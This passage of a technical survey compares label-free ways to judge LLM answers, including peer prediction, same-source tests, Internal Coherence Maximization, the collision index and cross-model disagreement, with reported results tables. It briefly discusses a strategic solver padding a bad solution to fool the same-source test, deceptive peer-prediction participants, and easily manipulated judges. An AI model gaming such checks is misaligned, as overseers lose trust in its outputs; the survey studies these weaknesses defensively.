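Peer prediction beat judging with checkers of up to half a billion parameters, but judging was better with larger ones. The largest judge gave the best result overall. If half the answers were right and the scores were roughly normally distributed, correlations of 0.19 and 0.24 would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.61 and 0.64.

The juror story alone does not easily account for the negative figures, which mean that wrong answers scored higher than correct ones. It predicts only that a capable predictor's scores should become uninformative. A larger reward for shared falsehoods would explain the negative figures.

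Averaging over whole subjects gives much better results in mathematics, where the correlation between a category's average score and its average accuracy was 0.80, but the correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. These averages can help compare models, but they hide most of the noise in individual answers. The paper's best advice may be to try several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers and keep the one that works best, because simply choosing the smallest model available would be risky.

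### Asking whether two texts share a source

In the bounded measure that Robertson and Koyejo proposed, a model decides whether two texts came from the same source, for example whether two summaries describe the same article. If TPR, the true positive rate, is its accuracy on same-source pairs and TNR, the true negative rate, is its accuracy on mismatched pairs, the score is

TPR + TNR − 1

A model that outputs "same source" 90% of the time regardless of the texts has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.1, so it scores zero. Perfect classification scores 1. In practice, the model is prompted to look for shared details that would be unlikely in unrelated texts and to grade the information gain as significant, little or none.

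This score estimates total variation mutual information, or TVD-MI, which is the total variation distance between the distribution of pairs from the same source and the distribution of pairs from independent sources. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that, apart from sampling error, a classifier's score can't exceed the true distance, and that the best possible classifier attains it. A poor classifier can therefore make the texts seem to share less information than they do, but not more.

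Robertson and Koyejo's theorem, mentioned earlier, limits how much shared information anyone can guarantee from N pairs without knowing the distribution. Suppose all N pairs in a sample are different. The sample then looks much the same whether there are endless possible pairs or only some multiple of N² equally likely ones. A trustworthy guarantee can't exceed the information in the second case. If f is the function that defines the measure, the ceiling is

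f(M)/M + (1 − 1/M) f(0), where M = 2kN²

Here k is any positive whole number. A guarantee with confidence 1 − δ stays below the ceiling with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k. The ceiling is log M for ordinary mutual information, where f(t) = t log t, and 1 − 1/M for total variation, where f(t) = |t − 1|/2. With 100 pairs and k = 10, M is 200,000, so the ceilings are 12.2 nats and 0.999995. Doubling the number of pairs adds only 1.4 nats to the first. The second is already almost 1, the largest value total variation can take.

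The theorem removes an obstacle for bounded measures, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular classifier will do well. It also covers only methods that use information about which pairs repeat and ignore the content of the texts, whereas a language model uses that content. As with peer prediction, evidence of how well the approach works in practice has to come from experiments.

### Results on ten tasks

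Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on two translation tasks, seven summarisation tasks and one set of reviews of machine learning papers. GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all the responses, following about 30 different instructions per task. Faithful responses were attempts to do the task accurately. Problematic ones either misrepresented the source, for instance by changing facts or hinting at conspiracies, or were low-effort.

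Each AUROC below is the probability that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic response to the same item. PMI and GPPM are the log-probability scores from the previous section. The judge could see the source text.

| Task | Same-source test | PMI | GPPM | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14 (news translation) | 0.710 | 0.664 | 0.703 | 0.654 |
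| Opus Books (literary translation) | 0.703 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 0.754 | 0.655 | 0.645 | 0.655 |
| PubMed (medical summaries) | 0.753 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.717 |
| Multi-News (summaries of several articles) | 0.755 | 0.695 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| BillSum (summaries of legislation) | 0.732 | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 0.762 | 0.706 | 0.669 | 0.686 |
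| Reddit TIFU (summaries of posts) | 0.772 | 0.689 | 0.638 | 0.655 |
| XSum (very short news summaries) | 0.767 | 0.714 | 0.694 | 0.645 |
| ICLR (peer reviews) | 0.544 | 0.484 | 0.417 | 0.483 |

The same-source test had the highest AUROC on nine of the ten tasks and averaged 0.73. PMI averaged 0.67, and GPPM and the judge both averaged 0.66. All four are useful but far from reliable, and none worked well on peer reviews.

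The same-source test used GPT-4o-mini as its classifier, while PMI used token probabilities from Llama-3.3-70B, so the difference in their AUROC could come from the model, the method or both. Comparing the same-source test with the judge is fairer, because the judge was also GPT-4o-mini. However, the judge's scores averaged its preferences over many comparisons, while the other methods used one pair at a time. Robertson and Koyejo preregistered their main analyses but added the AUROC analysis later.

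Effect sizes are a poor guide to how well the same-source test would do on a single response, because they average over many comparisons, which removes most of the noise. They make the method look far more powerful, with an average difference between good and problematic instructions of about five standard deviations for the same-source test. By the same measure, the judge with the source text did better than the same-source test on two tasks, Opus Books (3.50 against 3.08) and PubMed (8.14 against 6.53). It also did better on both when Llama-3.3-70B did all the classifying and judging.

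Without the source text, the judge could be badly wrong, and it clearly preferred problematic peer reviews to good ones. One instruction, perhaps the closest here to asking for a fabricated derivation, told the model to misrepresent a paper's methodology while keeping similar terminology and results. The judge scored those reviews at 0.913 and faithful ones at 0.909. The same-source test scored the misrepresentations lower, at 0.758 against 0.901, probably because a false account of the method has less in common with accurate reviews.

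Other problematic responses have little to do with fabricated reasoning. In the WMT14 task, five of the nine problematic instructions counted as low effort, including instructions to translate sarcastically and to translate in words a child could understand. The number of model calls could also be an issue when there are many responses to compare, since scoring every ordered pair of 30 responses takes 870 calls for each item.

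### Tampering with the text

Robertson and Koyejo also altered the Reddit summaries in four ways that left their meaning intact, then measured the AUROCs again.

| Alteration | Same-source test | PMI | GPPM | Judge with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.689 | 0.638 | 0.655 |
| Changing the case of letters at regular intervals | 0.707 | 0.618 | 0.562 | 0.598 |
| Standardising the format and adding short tags | 0.745 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.667 |
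| Padding with a string of X's | 0.759 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.649 |
| Inserting three-character markers throughout | 0.714 | 0.552 | 0.606 | 0.536 |

The same-source test's AUROC stayed above 0.70 every time, while the judge's fell close to chance in one case. But the test also started with the highest AUROC, and its average loss of 0.041 was almost the same as the judge's 0.043. It therefore remained the better detector but was not clearly more resistant to tampering. PMI lost the most, 0.098 on average. Three of the four alterations also raised average PMI scores, as expected when texts share a pattern unrelated to their content.

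None of these alterations was an intelligent attack. Robertson and Koyejo note that they didn't test an agent that deliberately maximises its overlap with another response. A solver that knew about the same-source test could do this by filling a bad solution with details that any solution to the problem would mention.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, using seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions, and found a different weakness. The researchers degraded texts, for example by deleting every other sentence, and checked whether the scores fell significantly. They also manipulated texts without adding information, for example by rephrasing them or making every claim more extreme, and checked whether the scores rose.

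| Score | Degradations missed, out of 37 | Manipulations that raised the score, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source test | 15 | 0 |
| Same-source test, statement by statement | 3 | 0 |
| GEM (PMI after rephrasing) | 5 | 7 |
| Four language model judges | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |

The ordinary same-source test resisted all 30 manipulations, but this is weak evidence of robustness because a score that never changed would do the same, while missing all 37 degradations. The test missed 15 of the 37, which suggests that it is fairly insensitive. Although the judges were easy to manipulate, their scores agreed best with human ratings. On one set of student reviews, the correlation with human ratings was 0.63 for the best judge, 0.48 for GEM and 0.04 for the ordinary same-source test.

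The statement-by-statement version is new and looks more promising. It splits a reference text into individual claims and asks a model whether the candidate text supports each one. It then repeats this with claims from an unrelated reference and compares the two results. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings on those student reviews.

One of the degradations reversed a review's overall verdict while keeping its structure and vocabulary. The ordinary same-source test missed this on two of the peer review datasets, and the statement-by-statement version caught it on both. Fabricated solutions are often similar, in that they address the right problem in the right terms but draw the wrong conclusions. For mathematics, one could ask whether solution A supports each claim in solution B, including the intermediate ones. But five of the seven datasets had trusted reference texts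 to compare against and the other two had reviews by other people, neither of which is available when every solution comes from the same unreliable solver.

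## Labelling many solutions together so that the labels predict one another

Solution PMI and peer prediction use the text of one answer to predict the text of another, while Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) predicts verdicts. It takes a batch of solutions and searches for a set of "correct" and "incorrect" labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM as a way to train models without human labels. On school mathematics, its labels were almost as useful for training as gold labels. Later tests suggest that simpler methods do about as well, and that methods of this kind can label solutions by features unrelated to sound reasoning.

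### The objective

Let D be a set of solutions xᵢ, each with its problem statement and a label yᵢ. The mutual predictability of the labels is

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled solutions)

To compute each term, the weak model reads the other solutions and their labels as worked examples, then reads xᵢ and assigns a probability to yᵢ. Each term therefore resembles one half of a judge score, computed after a long list of examples. P(D) reaches its maximum of zero when the model assigns every label a probability of 1 given the other labelled solutions.

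The second part of the objective, I(D), counts contradictions between labels. For mathematics, the rule is that two solutions to the same problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ. The full score is

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

Wen and colleagues start with α = 50. Their formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so each one lowers U by 2 points, as much as a 0.04 fall in P(D) would. This penalty is small, so it's not surprising that maximising U still left many contradictions. The search therefore also repairs them directly.

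### A search over four solutions

Suppose a weak model has to label four short solutions:

1. Eggs in 17 boxes of 6: "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so there are 102."
2. The same problem: "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 32, so there are 92."
3. Time to drive 30 km at 60 km/h: "30/60 = 0.5, so it takes half an hour."
4. Price of a £50 coat with 10% off: "50 − 10 = 40, so it costs £40."

The search starts by randomly labelling a few solutions, eight in the paper and two here. In this example, solutions 2 and 3 both start as "correct". With invented probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 for these labels, P is −1.14 and U is −57.0.

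The search then draws solution 1, and the model assigns a higher probability to the label "correct". That label contradicts the one on solution 2, so the repair step compares the three consistent ways of labelling the pair. The table also includes the contradictory labelling.

| Labels for solutions 1 and 2 | Probabilities of the labels on 1, 2 and 3 | P | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, correct (a contradiction) | 0.80, 0.45, 0.85 | −1.18 | −61.2 |
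| Correct, incorrect | 0.85, 0.80, 0.85 | −0.55 | −27.4 |
| Incorrect, correct | 0.30, 0.30, 0.70 | −2.76 | −138.2 |
| Incorrect, incorrect | 0.25, 0.70, 0.60 | −2.25 | −112.7 |

The second row has the highest score, which is also higher than the −57.0 from before the draw, so the search keeps that row and corrects a wrong starting label.

For solution 4, the model gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.70. Adding this label makes the other three slightly more predictable, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90. U still falls to −36.5, although all four labels are now right. Every extra label adds a negative term to the sum, so it lowers the score unless it makes the other labels much more predictable.

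The search accepts a label that lowers the score U with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T is a "temperature" equal to 10/(1 + 0.99 ln n) at step n. At step 2, with Δ = −9.1, the chance of accepting the new label is 22%. After 2,000 steps, the search would almost never accept the same drop. With α = 20, the chance at step 2 would be 54%, which is why Wen and colleagues sometimes lower α when the search rejects too many labels. The search can also draw a solution again and change its label, and on school mathematics it needed an average of 3.9 draws per solution.

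### Why identical labels predict themselves

The easiest way to make labels predictable is to make them all the same. Suppose 100 solutions form 50 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same problem. If every label is accurate, the weak model might give each one a probability of 0.8, so P is −22.3 and U is −1,116. If every solution is instead labelled "correct", a model given 99 of these labels will assign the next one a probability close to 1. At 0.99 each, P is −1.0. The 50 contradictions subtract 100 points, but U is still about −150, so the useless labelling scores much higher than the accurate one.

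Wen and colleagues attribute this to artifacts of in-context learning, the process by which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They guard against it with the consistency check, and the example suggests that the repair step matters more than the penalty. Repairs also have to happen early, because the published algorithm accepts a repair only if it raises the score. Once all 100 labels are "correct", changing one would add 2 points by removing a contradiction but subtract about 230 by introducing a label with a probability of about 0.01. If the search repairs contradictions as each label comes in, the pattern is less likely to form.

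The check matters more on some datasets than on others. Without it, labels for pairs of chatbot responses from the Alpaca dataset almost always collapsed to a single value, but labels on TruthfulQA rarely did. The rule for mathematics also allows every label to be the same, because calling every solution "incorrect" creates no contradiction. To avoid this, the search has to rely on its starting labels and the weak model's own knowledge.

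### Results on school mathematics

Wen and colleagues had the base model of Llama 3.1 8B label 2,560 solutions to GSM8K problems, then fine-tuned the same model on those labels. They measured how often the fine-tuned model correctly classified 2,971 other solutions. The gold labels reflected the working as well as the final answer, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each solution's steps with the reference steps.

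| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on gold labels | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning on ICM's labels | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels (majority of 10 votes) | 75.1% |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 67.0% |
| Asking the model without examples or training | about 48% |

CCS is an earlier unsupervised method. It looks for a direction in the model's internal activations along which contradictory statements get opposite values.

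ICM came within about one point of gold labels and beat labels from a much more capable model. Wen and colleagues didn't compare ICM with human labels on GSM8K, but on Alpaca, ICM's labels led to 68.0% accuracy and crowdsourced human labels to 65.5%. They also tested labels randomly altered to be exactly as accurate as ICM's. Those labels worked substantially worse, so label accuracy alone doesn't explain the result.

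These figures are less informative about fabricated reasoning. Even with gold labels, the model misclassified more than a fifth of the solutions, and the paper doesn't report how many of the test solutions had right answers with invalid steps. The problems are also easy. When Wen and colleagues used a version of ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, the assistant scored lower on mathematics and code than one trained with human labels, though higher on chat and safety.

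The basic method needs all the labelled solutions to fit in the weak model's context at once, which rules out large batches of long proofs. A scalable version divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and uses that model to relabel the part left out.

### Which ingredient does the work

Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of the method. They found that removing the consistency check often left the best results unchanged but made a collapse more likely.

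A 2026 follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues challenges this view. They tested simpler methods on the same datasets, including bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round serve as worked examples in the next. Bootstrapping with consistent labels closed 83% to 100% of the gap between using no examples and using many gold-labelled ones. On GSM8K, fine-tuning the model on its own first guesses, after making them consistent, was almost enough. Even randomly labelled examples raised GSM8K accuracy to about 61%, compared with 68% for gold-labelled examples.

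So the explicit search for mutually predictable labels may be unnecessary. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that mutual predictability could still matter, because bootstrapping tends to increase it indirectly by choosing each new label to fit earlier ones.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and the original settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without gold labels would not know when to stop. They didn't report an attempt on GSM8K, so its result stands for now. They question the TruthfulQA result (90.9% for ICM, 92.0% for gold labels) because the consistency rule used for it came from the true labels and could have leaked information about them.

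Speed is another reason to prefer the simpler methods. When solutions are labelled together, the number of passes through the model grows with the square of the number of solutions. Labelling 256 examples this way with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end GPUs, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

The consistency rule for GSM8K requires solutions with the same final answer to have the same label, which is a serious drawback for our purposes. The symmetry argument and the tangent-line proof both give 64 as the largest value of abc, so they would have to be labelled both correct or both incorrect. To detect invalid reasoning behind right answers, one would have to drop that requirement.

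### Labels that follow another feature

The objective does not require the labels to track correctness. Suppose the longer solution to every problem is labelled "correct" and the shorter one "incorrect". Once the weak model picks up the pattern, it can easily predict each label from the others, and two solutions with different answers are never both "correct". This labelling could therefore score as well as the true one, or better if the model can judge length more reliably than mathematics.

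The objection predates ICM. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features, not only knowledge, satisfy the consistency conditions behind CCS. In its experiments, unsupervised methods seemed to pick out whichever feature was most prominent in the activations.

Wen and colleagues reply that ICM addresses the problem by adding mutual predictability. This helps only if correctness is the easiest feature for the weak model to predict. The prompt steers the model toward correctness by asking whether a claim is true, and that may be enough in ordinary school mathematics.

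Their own failure case shows how far the method depends on this. They built pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. This is unsurprising, since nobody could have inferred the preference from that prompt. But if a weak model has no clear concept of a valid proof, validity could be as hard for it to find as the preference for the sun.

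Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the objection more directly. They used bootstrapping as a cheaper stand-in for ICM, along with several methods that read the model's activations. For each GSM8K problem they took one right and one wrong solution, chose one of the two at random, and gave it an extra feature:

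- When the prompt stated that a character agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points.
- Rewriting the solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2.

A fabricated solution that claims someone's endorsement could therefore do more damage than one with an odd style. On political statements, bootstrapping and most of the other methods followed the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. But the most prominent feature didn't always determine the labels. On news comments, bootstrapping was the only method to follow the prompt when it asked about sexual content instead of general toxicity.

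In a post about the same study, Canavan and colleagues report that answer length was among the features that hurt performance at detecting malicious computer commands. When they mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, bootstrapping classified every politically liberal answer as correct. A weak model might be similarly overconfident about proofs that are too hard for it to judge.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest reply to the objection. It defines coherence as the joint log-probability of a set of answers, with each answer conditioned on those before it. ICM's objective is a close variant that conditions each label on all the others. The paper argues that a set of answers can't score well just by being consistent, because the model's training data makes most consistent falsehoods improbable. It leaves open whether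 this is enough to single out the truth.

The argument works best for falsehoods that contradict much of the model's training data. A rule such as "longer solutions are correct" doesn't contradict any particular fact, and a popular misconception may fit the training data very well.

Their own experiment also shows that coherence and accuracy can diverge. They had Llama-3.2-1B repeatedly revise its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy averaged 24.9% at the start and 35.6% after 40 rounds, but 45.9% in each run's best round. That last figure is inflated because some rounds do well by luck, and identifying the best round requires an answer key. In preliminary runs, the process sometimes collapsed, and they suspect the model had settled on answers that were coherent but often wrong.

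Some later evidence favours ICM. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used it to infer the opinions of people from different countries and political groups. On two survey datasets, accuracy was about eight points higher with examples labelled by ICM than with examples whose labels were equally accurate but less coherent. This supports the earlier comparison with randomly altered labels. But the right answer in these surveys is whatever most of the group believes, and people's opinions tend to go together, so coherence is a more natural guide there than in mathematics. The method also needs a capable enough model. With OLMo-3-7B, using ICM's examples gave worse results than using no examples on three of four datasets.

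Mahbub and colleagues corrected large errors with a few human labels, which they supplied for the questions whose labels were hardest to predict from the rest. For Nigeria, four such labels raised accuracy by more than 30 points, to 70%, while four labels on random questions gave only 42%. An expert could similarly check the solutions in a batch whose labels are hardest to predict. But if the labels consistently follow length or style, they may all be easy to predict, and the expert would have no obvious solutions to check first.

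## Wrong solutions that agree with each other

Solution PMI gives a fabricated solution a low score only if it has little in common with the other solutions. Majority voting, which selects the most common final answer, similarly assumes that right answers agree and wrong ones differ from one another. But wrong answers to the same problem often match, and do so more often when the solver reasons at length before answering. Agreement is still a good indicator of which answers are right, but it is badly misleading when the solver makes the same error every time.

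### The collision index

The collision index is the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose six solutions to the earlier problem of maximising abc are wrong. Four give 60, one gives 54 and one gives 48. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ways to draw one wrong solution and then another, and in 4 × 3 = 12 of them both answers are 60. The index is 12/30 = 0.4. It would be 0 if all six answers differed and 1 if they were all the same.

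The index counts only wrong final answers. If a solver wrote the invalid symmetry argument six times and got the correct answer, 64, each time, the shared error wouldn't affect the index.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in training as well as in how they answer, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, which can run with or without a reasoning chain on the same weights. Two sizes of Qwen3, each run in both modes, and four other models answered 1,171 problems eight times each, giving 74,944 samples.

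The table gives the average collision index with reasoning off and then on. The first three benchmarks are competition mathematics with open-ended answers, and the last two are multiple choice.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (4 options) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
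| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.13. Errors were far from random even without reasoning. Choosing evenly among the wrong options would give an index of 0.33 on GPQA-Diamond, which has three, and 0.11 on MMLU-Pro, which has nine. On AIME, by contrast, most pairs of wrong answers still differed with reasoning on, so the assumption of scattered errors is more accurate for hard problems with open-ended answers.

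The two modes could be failing on different problems, which would skew the comparison. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B had at least two wrong samples on only 25 MATH-500 problems, compared with 117 with reasoning off, and those 25 may be unusually misleading. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had at least two wrong samples. One of the ten comparisons, AMC with the 32B model, had only seven such problems, too few to include. The index rose in all of the other nine, by a median of 0.12.

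The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 95% confidence interval included zero in four of the ten original comparisons and five of the nine matched ones. The ten comparisons come from two models in one family, so they are not independent. On MATH-500, all four model configurations with reasoning had a higher index than the four without, but there were exceptions on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

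Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers, for example from 292 to 143 on AIME with the 8B model. This is weaker evidence because fewer errors would produce fewer distinct answers anyway, and the model was wrong on 28% of AIME samples with reasoning, compared with 81% without it.

### Why voting did not get worse

More collisions should make majority voting less useful, but reasoning also reduces the number of problems on which collisions matter. If most samples are right, the vote is right no matter how the errors are distributed. Althoubi calls the problems on which fewer than half of the samples are right the "danger zone". On average, 36.9% of problems were in this zone with reasoning off and 13.6% with reasoning on.

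The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors for models with and without reasoning. In the danger zone, where only a minority of samples were right, voting seemed to work less well with reasoning. It selected the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without, but this difference was not statistically significant.

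Agreement also remained a good way to rank answers to different problems. For the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on, its AUROC for final answers was 0.92 and 0.94 on MATH-500 and 0.81 and 0.83 on the other benchmarks combined. With reasoning off, AUROC was slightly higher in all four cases.

Althoubi tried seven ways of giving confident samples more weight in a vote, on eight models and five benchmarks. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities, the model's assessment of its own answer, and solution length. None of the 280 combinations of method, model, and benchmark significantly beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes selected the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. These tests used only the solver's own signals, so they don't rule out a gain from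 weighting by a second model's judge scores.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found a likely reason for the lack of improvement. The study measured the margin by which Qwen2.5-7B favoured the answer it wrote over the best alternative on GPQA-Diamond. Correct samples had large margins somewhat more often than wrong ones when all questions were pooled, but not among samples from the same question. So the margin helps to identify questions the model is likely to get wrong, but not to choose among its answers to one question, as a vote requires. Even samples that disagreed with the most common answer had a median margin of at least 20 nats.

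The solver may even be more confident when it is wrong. Althoubi fitted a linear model that predicted correctness from six signals, including the log-probability of the answer. For Qwen3-8B, the coefficient on log-probability was +0.13 with reasoning off and −0.18 with reasoning on, so more confident answers were more likely to be wrong when the model reasoned first. One explanation is that the reasoning has already determined the answer, right or wrong, before the model writes it down.

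This reversal is one of the study's less secure findings. Each coefficient comes from a single fit that also includes agreement, so it doesn't show how log-probability would perform alone. For Qwen3-32B, the coefficient was negative in both modes, at −0.08 with reasoning off and −0.38 with it on. Still, anyone using a solver's confidence should check its direction on that solver, in the mode they plan to use.

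### Errors repeated in every sample

The worst case for any measure of agreement is a solver that gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues call this a "self-consistent error" in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They sampled 15 answers to each question and counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's most probable answer. They then compared how well several methods separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors.

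The table gives the range of AUROCs across four solvers with 7 to 14 billion parameters each and two sets of short factual questions, SciQ and TriviaQA.

| Method | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies between samples) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| The solver's average log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The solver's probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

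For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy's score for detecting wrong answers fell from 0.88 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. This follows almost directly from the definition, since an error repeated in every sample has an entropy near zero. Such an error looks as trustworthy as a right answer that is equally consistent, and more trustworthy than a right answer that varies. The solver's judgment of its own answer, which is close to a judge score, held up better because it doesn't depend on variation between samples.

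Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues found that as model size increased from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Resampling may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

On harder questions, a model's samples often agree on a wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 samples agreed on most GPQA-Diamond questions, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Bahuguna found that voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the same benchmark's questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a large vote will nearly always select the wrong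 one. Average accuracy still rose slightly for both models because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions.

Agreement was a very poor guide in Bahuguna's tests. The high collision rates that Althoubi found with reasoning off fit this result better than Althoubi's own suggestion that reasoning explains it. Reasoning can't be the full explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

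### What shared errors would do to solution PMI

These studies compared answers, not the PMI between full solutions, so applying their findings to solution PMI is an inference. Suppose we add two sound solutions to the six wrong ones from the first example. As in the earlier examples, the two sound solutions have a PMI of 60 and unrelated solutions have a PMI of 12. Suppose also that the four solutions with the answer 60 all use the same invalid argument, so each pair of them also has a PMI of 60.

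| Solutions | Average PMI with the other seven |
|---|---|
| Four that share an invalid argument | (3 × 60 + 4 × 12)/7 = 32.6 |
| Two sound solutions | (1 × 60 + 6 × 12)/7 = 18.9 |
| Two with unrelated errors | 12.0 |

Solution PMI would catch the two isolated errors, but the shared error ranks first, so anyone who accepted the top-ranked solution would accept an invalid one. Drawing more samples from the same solver wouldn't help, because the shared error would keep appearing at about the same rate. The peer prediction experiments showed a similar reversal with the larger predictor once at least half of the participants were deceptive.

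Real solutions could differ from this example in either direction. Two solutions can reach the same wrong answer by different routes, which would lower their PMI. If the weak model tends to make the same mistake, it may also predict that mistake easily from the problem alone, so the other solution adds less. The highest scores would then go to shared mistakes that the weak model wouldn't make itself, which cross-model perplexity has a better chance of catching.

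Solutions can also share an invalid argument that leads to the right answer. If a solver always uses the symmetry argument for abc, all its solutions will predict each other well and agree on 64. Neither voting nor solution PMI would detect the flaw.

### Comparing the solver with other models

If a solver repeats its own mistakes, other models may make different ones. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add a measure of disagreement between models to the usual measure of disagreement among the solver's own answers. Both use the similarity in meaning between two answers, estimated from text embeddings:

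self-disagreement = 1 − (average similarity among the solver's answers)

cross-model disagreement = (average similarity among the solver's answers) − (average similarity between the solver's answers and other models' answers)

Adding self-disagreement and cross-model disagreement cancels out the similarity among the solver's own answers, so the total is 1 minus the average similarity to the other models' answers. Suppose a solver repeats one answer exactly, and its average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.4. Self-disagreement is 0, which looks safe, but cross-model disagreement and the total are both 0.6.

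Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared ten samples from the solver with ten from the five models, two from each. The total had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on every task. On HotpotQA, whose factual questions require several pieces of information, the average was 0.73 for the total and 0.58 for self-disagreement.

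The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, the only mathematics task, where the average rose from 0.62 to 0.65. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the five solvers on that task, the result fell from 0.73 to 0.63. When a solver disagrees with less accurate models, the other models may often be the ones that are wrong. This matters when only weak models are available to check a strong solver, although on factual questions from TriviaQA the method still helped when the solver was much larger than the others. The score can also flag a valid solution as an error because its method or wording differs, which is likely more common with derivations than with short factual answers.

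The method also misses errors that the models share, and estimates of how common these are vary widely. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This figure understates the overlap because it excludes cases in which Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

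Choosing a model from another family may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, but also between more accurate models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not be enough. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

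p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates to 10% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%, so a more accurate checker can help more than a more independent one.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. True-or-false claims are a hard test for pairing different families, because two models that are both wrong must give the same verdict. On an open-ended problem, they could give different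 wrong answers.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

### Running the programs

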